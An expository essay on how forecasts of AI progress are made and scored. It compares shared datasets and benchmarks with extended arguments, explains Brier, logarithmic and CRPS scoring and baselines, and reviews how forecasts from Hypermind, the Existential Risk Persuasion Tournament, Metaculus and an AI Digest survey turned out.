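# Data and argument in forecasting AI progress

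## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Academics, research nonprofits, think tanks and hobbyists on prediction websites all do it. Some collect numbers, such as test scores or the amount of computing that went into each new system. Some give single reasons for expecting a particular outcome. Others produce long reports and models that run from today's systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as a person. It is an open question how much the numbers and the single reasons improve forecasts, compared with the long reports.

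Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the long-term effects of AI, gave one answer in 2021. She told Daniel Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that projects tend to be better when they add something empirical to what the community knows. Her reason had to do with readers. Someone who meets another person's overall opinion has to decide whether they would have reached it too, and usually can't tell. Someone who learns a fact about cotton gins can add it to whatever they already believe. (The cotton gins were a real case. AI Impacts splits large questions, such as whether AI progress will come in a sudden jump, into small historical ones, and one of these was whether fairly good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's.)

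Filan pointed out that the AI Impacts page Grace had just called most useful to outsiders was mostly a list of arguments and counterarguments. Grace replied that she did not draw the line between empirical and non-empirical work. She said an argument that readers had not heard before can be useful in the way a fact is, provided it is "modular", meaning that they can use it on its own. AI Impacts arranged its pages accordingly, with a takeaway at the top and the support below for readers who wanted to check it. Grace also conceded that low-level findings are hard to use for people who are not putting time into the larger question themselves.

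Evidence from forecasting tournaments gives some support to her worry about other people's opinions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares human readers' ratings of forecasters' written explanations with the accuracy of the forecasts. Across 5,190 forecasts, the correlation was 0.07. It rose to 0.40 when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 141 forecasters who had at least ten explanations with three or more ratings each. Readers therefore get a fair idea of how well someone forecasts from many of that person's explanations, but almost none from a single one. Reports on AI may be easier or harder to judge than tournament explanations, but a reader often has only one report to go on.

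Grace's claim is about what readers can use. Showing whether using it makes their forecasts more accurate requires scoring those forecasts.

### Data, considerations and arguments

A *shared dataset* here means data that people other than its makers can download, check and reuse. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, maintains several. Its *Making sense of AI* lists databases of AI hardware, investment, data centres and training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), and commits the organisation to publishing its research by default. Outsiders need more than open access to check a dataset, as later reanalyses show. Epoch AI's compute figures are partly estimates, because companies don't always disclose how much compute they used.

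A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. One well-known benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), tests knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, while human experts score around 90%. Leading systems then scored so close together near the top that the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation.

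A *consideration* is a single reason or fact that bears on a question and that a reader can use without accepting its author's overall view. For example, Grace told Filan that chess programs played at roughly amateur level from early on, then took something like 50 years to surpass the best humans. This counts against the common claim that AI will pass quickly from below human level to far above it, and that narrower skills have already followed this pattern. It does not settle the claim, because Grace said she had not checked other skills systematically.

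An *extended argument* is a long chain of reasoning, or a model with many parts, whose conclusion depends on several premises that nobody has measured. The best-known AI example is Biological Anchors, a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates the compute needed to train an AGI from the computing power of the human brain, the computation in a human lifetime, or the computation in all of evolution, then projects when that much compute will be available. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the step from brain-equivalent computing to AGI is an assumption, and that modest changes in the biological estimates move the forecast by decades. Cotra's median date was about 2050 in the original report and about 2040 in her 2022 update. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and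 others, is also an extended argument, though it is written as a story.

Few forecasts rely purely on data or purely on argument. Biological Anchors rests partly on measured hardware trends, and even extending a trend line requires judgement about which data to use. Sarma and colleagues' review for the RAND Corporation, written largely by language models that researchers directed and checked, sorts current methods into four groups and adds company spending as an indirect signal. All of these combine data with judgement, in different proportions.

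| Method | Material it draws on | Judgement it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Opinions of AI researchers | Every answer, and the wording of the question |
| Crowd forecasts and prediction markets | Probabilities or bets from many people | Each person's estimate, and the choice of a target that can be settled |
| Compute-centric models | Hardware costs, training compute, records of how performance grows with scale | How much compute AGI requires |
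| Trend extrapolation | Benchmark scores, compute records | Which trend matters, and how long it will last |
| Investment | Company spending on AI infrastructure | Why the companies are spending |

They rate compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of specific dates as weak ones. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it has been, so they don't show that data produces better forecasts.

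The supply of data has also changed. In 2023, Nuño Sempere wrote in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that forecasters normally start from historical frequencies and trends, but that few people were gathering these systematically for AI. He wanted regular data series on the price of computation, model size, benchmark performance and funding, and credited Epoch with starting this work. He also complained about vague questions and slow answers, which more data could not have fixed.

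### Settling a question and scoring the answer

A forecast can be scored only after someone settles the question, so forecasting sites set a *resolution* rule for each question in advance. Small differences in wording can change the answers a great deal. In a 2016 survey that Grace described to Filan, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. When she and her colleagues asked instead about the automation of all occupations, the answer was about 120 years. Technical quantities also depend on definitions. Sempere observes that the price of a computing operation depends on the numerical precision and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. His group defined a "leading lab" as one that had, in the last two years, trained a model within a factor of 100 of the largest then in existence. Applying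 that rule requires a good record of training runs, so a shared dataset can make a question answerable even if no forecaster consulted it.

Deadlines can bias scores in a less obvious way. The question "Will an AI system pass this test before 2030?" can resolve early only as Yes, because a No can't be confirmed until 2030. If such forecasts are scored in 2027, the resolved questions will include too many Yes answers, and people who expected fast progress will look better than they should. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which an evaluator could already have confirmed every possible answer. They also warn that questions can be resolved incorrectly. One earlier project that resolved questions by automated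 search reported error rates of 1–5%.

For yes/no questions, the most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Reversing its sign gives log loss, for which lower is again better. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 25% to a new system passing some exam by December, and a third person, who knows nothing, says 50%.

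| Forecast | Brier score if it passes | Log loss if it passes | Brier score if it fails | Log loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 1.39 | 0.0625 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The system passes, so the forecaster who said 25% scores better than the one who said 10% on either measure, and the person who knew nothing scores better than both. A single result like this is very weak evidence of who estimated the odds better. Over many questions of the same kind, the 10% forecaster would have the better Brier score if fewer than 17.5% of the events happened, and the 25% forecaster would if more did.

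Both measures are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they actually believe. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, gives the example of a rule that sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster put on the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average under that rule, but could score 0.80 by saying 5%.

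The two proper rules diverge when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Someone who gave 0.1% rather than 1% to an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.998 instead of 0.980, but a log loss of 6.9 instead of 4.6. If the forecast was exactly zero, the log loss is infinite. This matters for AI because many disputes are about unlikely, very large events. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, in which people who say "no change" build up the better record for decades and then fail badly. If one catastrophe comes in 50 years, the Brier scores add up to 0.98 for those who said 2% every year and 1.00 for those who said zero, so the totals barely separate the group that understood the risk from the group that didn't.

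*Calibration* is a separate quality. Forecasters are well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which they gave 10% happened, about half of those to which they gave 50%, and so on. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is clearly more useful. She also scores better on both scoring rules, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast, and a log loss of 0.032 against 0.056.

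Many AI questions ask for a number or a date, for example the top score on some benchmark at the end of the year. The forecaster then supplies a whole probability distribution, and a common measure of it is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The idea is to turn the one question into many yes/no questions. For every threshold x, read off the probability F(x) that the forecast puts on the answer being x or less, score that with the Brier rule, and average over all thresholds. With the possible answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and y as the true value,

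CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where the bracketed term is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Say the benchmark score turns out to be 70%. A flat forecast, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, gets a CRPS of 0.123. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 60% and 80% gets 0.017, and one that spreads it between 30% and 50% gets 0.267, more than twice as bad as complete ignorance. The logarithmic score works for numbers too, using the height of the probability curve at the true value. It takes no account of near misses, so Metaculus adds a small constant to every curve to keep the penalties finite.

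### Baselines

These scores mean little without a baseline for comparison. In 2023 Metaculus staff scored the site's resolved AI questions. On 64 yes/no questions, the community's median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so a critic had called the site's record "near chance". The staff replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability lay between about 30% and 70%, and that AI questions are probably harder than most. On 88 numerical questions, the community beat the baseline by a much clearer margin, with a CRPS of 0.096 against 0.172 for a flat forecast.

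The crowd therefore knew something about AI, at least by 2023, but a flat distribution is easy to beat. If a benchmark's top score has risen every year, anyone can predict that it probably won't fall to zero next year. A tougher test is a *baseline forecast* that already contains the easy information, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and the Metaculus analysis did not include one. This matters a lot for Grace's claim because a trend line is itself a product of shared data. If experts with elaborate views cannot beat it, most of their accuracy comes from the data.

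Comparing scores across different sets of questions requires similar care. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b, the share of such events that happen, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages 0.125. One who knows only base rates for the rare events, but improves the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1 and ranks higher. Some researchers now correct for this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), for instance, reports a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Without such a correction, a score of 0.10 in one tournament and 0.20 in another may differ only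 because the questions were different.

### Why AI forecasts are hard to score

The outcomes of AI benchmark questions tend to be correlated. A new training method, or one strong model that arrives in November rather than January, can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science at once. A forecaster who expected fast progress is then right about all of them, or wrong about all of them if the year is slower. According to a formula from survey statistics, n questions whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty questions are therefore equivalent to about two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about four if it is 0.2.

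Paleka and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an election. Many political questions for 2025 depended on who won the American presidency in 2024, so a forecaster who treated one result as certain had an even chance of an excellent score on the whole set, while an honest forecaster who averaged over both results had almost no chance of coming top. Whoever leads a table of this kind has probably been overconfident and lucky. Metaculus reduces the problem by changing the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date, but little of the AI record is long enough for that yet. Metaculus's 2023 analysis simulated how far luck could move the Brier score, but it treated the 64 questions as independent, so the true range was probably wider.

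The questions that people can settle also differ from the ones they care about. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) says that a good question for comparing forecasters resolves in reasonable time, can be answered better with better research, and has a probability that is not close to 0% or 100%. These criteria are sensible, but they exclude most questions about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Sempere found the remaining questions uninspiring. The first question in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress was how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030, and he could not see what decision depended on the answer. Some ideas are broad, such as human-level AI, for which his colleague Misha Yagudin knew at least five definitions. For these, Sempere suggested asking several overlapping questions and combining them in an index,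 though this would mean more work and some tedium for the forecasters.

Making a question precise enough to settle can also change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues argue that prediction sites probably give earlier dates for AGI than expert surveys do partly because a definition that precise is easier to satisfy. Requiring questions to resolve cleanly also favors some kinds of evidence over others. The AI questions that do so are very often about the next value in a published series, where data should help most. A long argument about what happens after AI systems begin to automate research can rarely be scored this way.

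Long-range forecasts are also hard to score because their outcomes are so far off. Nobody has a track record on AGI, because it has not arrived under any agreed definition, and Sarma and colleagues see no guarantee that accuracy on short, well-specified questions carries over to long, vague ones. They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people with proven forecasting records and specialists in the subject still disagreed widely about AI risk after months of discussion. Sempere suggests that practice on short-range questions may teach the wrong habits, since "things change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting next month but may be bad advice for forecasting 2040. Rewards for accuracy also fail when the predicted outcome is extreme, because a prize for predicting human extinction is worth nothing and one for predicting unimaginable wealth is worth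 little to people who already have it.

The workarounds are only partly satisfying. One can ask what another group of forecasters will say a year from now, which resolves quickly but measures opinion. One can also look at old long-range forecasts in other fields. Sempere mentions a study in which experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. That score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because anyone could get it by stating the base rate for events that happen about one time in thirteen. A third option is to have people with rival long-range views bet on the next few years. Sempere was disappointed that a series of discussions in late 2021 around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about catastrophe from AI, did not produce a string of large bets. Some of the views differed sharply about how things would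 end but implied too little about the short term for their holders to bet on it.

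## Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 and how they turned out

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine learning group at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. He found them through Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate probabilities. The benchmarks were MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects; MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had published; Something Something v2, which tests recognition of actions in video; and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests recognition of pictures altered to fool the system. The current records were public, so the forecasters could look them up.

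In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt set the first year's forecasts against the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A 90% interval is a range that should contain the answer nine times out of ten. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. They would do so somewhat more often if progress in language models lifted scores on both MATH and MMLU, which seems likely.

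The record score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to rise about 6 percentage points by June 2022, but it rose 43. They had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so a score they expected to take nearly four years came in less than one. Many of them thought a score above 20% in 2022 was extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Steinhardt also expected slower progress, and found the 52% forecast for 2025 surprisingly high when he first saw it.

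### Why the forecasters missed MATH

Weak incentives could explain part of the error. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be. Steinhardt doubted that these problems explained the miss, because forecasters who did not face them were surprised too. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software that let them draw any distribution they liked. They gave about a 25% chance to a 2026 score above 50.3%, a level reached four years earlier, in 2022. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had posted his own numbers, commented that he had not reached the width limit on MATH and that his prediction was just poor. He thought the limit might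 have mattered on MMLU, and gave perhaps a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the result.

The forecasters had too little benchmark data for it to help much. One reader of Steinhardt's review recalled that the only MATH results at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, neither of which had used the later technique of writing out its reasoning step by step. Two low scores were not enough to show a trend, so the forecasters had to decide for themselves how fast scores on a new mathematics test tend to rise, and they chose a slow rate. The same reader suggested that a better source of evidence was how scores on other benchmarks had changed just after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, which is almost exactly what happened on MATH. The reader picked this case with hindsight, and one case would not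 have justified predicting 50%. But a table of such histories would have taken little work to make, and it should have led people to widen their forecasts.

Seeing the current score may have misled some forecasters. One participant recalled that Hypermind plotted current values beside the questions, and suspected that this led less-informed forecasters to predict low numbers.

The outcome also depended on timing. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts resolved. Until then, the record was about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and nobody would now cite it as an example of people underestimating AI. When a benchmark's record moves in jumps like this, a forecast needs two peaks, one near the current score and one far above it. Lifland said he would have put more weight on high scores if Hypermind had let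 him combine several curves, as Metaculus does, though he thought the result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt decided to publish forecasts of his own. In July 2022 his research group spent an hour brainstorming reasons, looking up information and discussing their estimates. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how many points they might add. The sources included larger models, more mathematical training text, better step-by-step reasoning, and better ways of choosing among several attempted answers. He based the forecast largely on these considerations, along with overall trends, and readers could accept or reject each consideration separately.

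Steinhardt's forecast did well. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reported that MATH had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and MMLU had reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. His reasoning held up less well. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text too, and had overlooked the possibility that the next model to set a record would have less mathematical training than Minerva. The new record came from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

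Hypermind's forecasters did badly on MMLU again, although they had a month longer than Steinhardt to revise. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, though Steinhardt pointed out that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. The actual score fell far outside their distribution. A simple calculation from known results would have shown that this forecast was too low, which was not the case for their failed MATH forecast in 2021. On MATH in the 2022 round, they did better than Steinhardt, because their forecast was narrower and still included the actual score.

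Steinhardt's success is modest evidence that itemised reasons, combined with public results, can produce good forecasts. It covers only two questions, and by July 2022 the MATH record had just jumped by 43 points, which was a strong reason to expect further gains. In 2022, partly from informal conversations, Steinhardt had the impression that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He reversed that view in 2023, when experts who had written down formal forecasts did better than the generalist forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the two years together as support for his earlier view.

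### Superforecasters and domain experts

Those experts had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The others were *domain experts*, chosen for their knowledge of a subject. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants worked through four stages that rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

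Four of the resolved questions were about AI test results. One concerned QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and another the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

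| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score was (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and the experts' was (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but this makes little difference to the Brier score. The gap is clearer in log loss, which is 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters.

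The other three questions asked for a number, so the percentages are presumably the probabilities forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Well-calibrated forecasters would average 50%. By that standard, the experts moderately underestimated progress, and the superforecasters badly underestimated it.

Two problems limit what can be concluded from the difference between the groups. The Olympiad question could resolve by 2025 only if AI succeeded, so it has the deadline bias that Paleka and colleagues warned about. The four outcomes are also correlated. If the average correlation was 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.6 independent questions.

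The experts may also have done better partly because they had more information, rather than because they reasoned better. In their first forecasts for MATH in 2024, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%, because they had missed Minerva, which came out close to the deadline for that stage. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about it in time. One participant later wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Early access to data of this kind can give experts an advantage.

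After seeing the new data, the superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts a lot before the final stage, and at least one cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Even so, they gave the actual outcome a probability of only 9.3%. They had used a published result to correct their starting point but still underestimated how fast progress would be from there.

### Human forecasters against simple rules

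Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants did know something useful. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

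If this held for AI, it would strongly support Grace's preference for data, because anyone with a published series and a spreadsheet could do as well as the pooled judgement of 169 skilled or knowledgeable people. But most of the 38 questions were probably not much like AI questions. The Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change works well for such questions. In 2024, for example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

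On the AI benchmarks, by contrast, forecasters predicted some progress but less than occurred, so a forecast of "no change" would have missed by even more. The strong overall record of the "no change" rule must therefore come from other subjects.

The trend rule's performance on AI is less clear, because the Institute's summary does not give a separate comparison for the AI questions. The history of MATH suggests that the result could depend heavily on how one draws the trend. Forecasters in July 2022 had two record scores to extrapolate from, 6.9% in August 2021 and 50.3% at the end of June 2022. A straight line through them reaches 100% around the middle of 2023. Drawing the line in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids impossible scores and spreads out those near 0% and 100%. On this scale the record rises from −2.60 to 0.01 in ten and a half months, and another year at the same pace gives 3.0,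 or about 95%.

| Forecast for MATH in June 2023 | Predicted score | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 19 too low |
| Straight line | 100% | 30 too high |
| Straight line in log-odds | 95% | 25 too high |
| Actual result | 69.6% | |

Steinhardt's forecast was only slightly too high, so in this case judgement was more accurate than all three trend rules. But two points make a very poor trend, and a fair backtest needs longer series and many more benchmarks.

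### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus has a larger set of resolved questions, all about AI. The claim that the crowd's record on them was "near chance" came from Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023), which cited a score of 0.237 for AI from the site's track record page, compared with 0.126 for all subjects. The Metaculus staff's 2023 review found a score of 0.207 for AI, mainly because it covered four of the site's AI categories and Grilo covered one.

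The staff's larger sample is a better guide to the whole record, but their comparison with a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, was generous. About 36.5% of the yes/no questions in Grilo's category resolved Yes. Someone who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.365 × 0.635 = 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237. Nobody could have known the exact share in advance, but regular users could probably have guessed that most questions resolve No. If the share of Yes answers was similar in the larger sample, the community's score of 0.207 still beats 0.232, but by less than it beats 0.25.

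An earlier check, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found a Brier score of 0.2027. A perfectly calibrated crowd with the same probabilities would have had an expected score of 0.2032. The crowd therefore seems to have judged its own uncertainty fairly well, but its forecasts were often too close to 50% to earn a good score.

Scores also depend on when the forecast is read. In a reply about his analysis, Grilo gave the community's average on AI as 0.198 at the time of resolution, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier. The last figure, which is based on only 13 questions, is no better than forecasting 50% every time. On the same 13 questions, the site's own weighted forecast, the "Metaculus Prediction", scored 0.107. It gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result further from 50%. It also beat the plain community median on the staff's 64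 yes/no questions, scoring 0.182 against 0.207, but did slightly worse on the numerical questions, with a CRPS of 0.103 against 0.096. Peter Mühlbacher, a staff member who co-wrote the review, said that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst of these questions, and that pushing its forecasts further had increased the penalty for its errors, especially under the logarithmic score.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over all AI questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. He found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But when he separated the questions by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of new AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated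 economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. The benchmark result agrees with the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament. The other results are a reason not to assume that forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks also underestimate AI progress in general.

Prieto had doubts about some of his evidence. Several hardware questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI models. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He also found that forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those less than a year ahead. Grilo's figures did show a decline, but Prieto scored different questions with a different measure.

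About 70% of the forecasts in Prieto's sample did better than a flat distribution. Like the staff's review, his analysis did not use a trend line as a baseline, so even these larger samples cannot show whether people forecast better than they would have by extending the published series.

### Short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk

Many people would like to use scored forecasts to decide whom to believe about catastrophes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the persuasion tournament gave higher estimates of long-run risk than superforecasters did, especially for AI. The specialists' forecasts on the AI benchmarks were also more accurate, which could be taken as a sign that their view of the risks is sounder too.

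The individual results do not support that conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast well in the short run were not consistently more or less worried than those who had forecast badly.

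This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions and would hide a real connection. If one fifth of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, and the true correlation between skill and estimates of risk were 0.3, the observed correlation would be only about 0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13. With 169 people, it would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The accuracy measure also combined questions about AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons, so someone with unusually good judgement about AI could easily have had an average score.

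Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.980 and 0.828 if he does, and 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he doesn't. The second outcome would favor the superforecasters but hardly change either group's average.

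## Forecasts made since late 2024 and how they turned out

In late 2024, people who follow AI were debating whether progress had begun to stall. AI Digest, a website about AI trends for general readers, ran a public survey in which people forecast where a set of indicators would stand at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and received 421 usable responses, though respondents could skip questions. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) presents the questions and early results. Epoch AI reviewed the final results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

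Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The results therefore measure how well people who already expected fast progress could predict one year of it.

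Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use. FrontierMath has several hundred original, very hard mathematics problems. Another question asked about the combined annualised revenue (the latest month times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Another asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

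| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
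| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 13 and 20 points too low on OSWorld and Cybench. It was closer than a forecast of no change on all five. For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 people also gave an 80% interval, and on average 81% of these intervals contained the result. This is much better than Hypermind's forecasters did in 2021, but five related outcomes in one year are too few to show that the respondents were well calibrated.

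Some of the results are rough. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if tested. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, so the starting value and the result come from largely different tests. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, and the share of intervals in the table may be based on the older figure.

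On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they led to a median forecast of 88%, which was close to the ceiling. All the models that Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so the forecast required one system to solve slightly more than all of those models combined.

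The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and both happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median was 30% for a rise from medium to high. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, but OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest said at the time that it would not be able to resolve the question. OpenAI also dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast can't be scored. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14 if the disputed question is excluded and 0.26 if it is included, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

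### Did better data produce the better forecasts?

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but had a mixed record on AI's effects in the world. It suggests that this was partly because they had less high-quality data on those effects to extrapolate, and recommends collecting more. If that explanation is right, the survey would support Grace's view that forecasters need shared data. But the explanation is an interpretation of a handful of results. Testing it would require asking two random groups the same question and showing the past data to only one of them.

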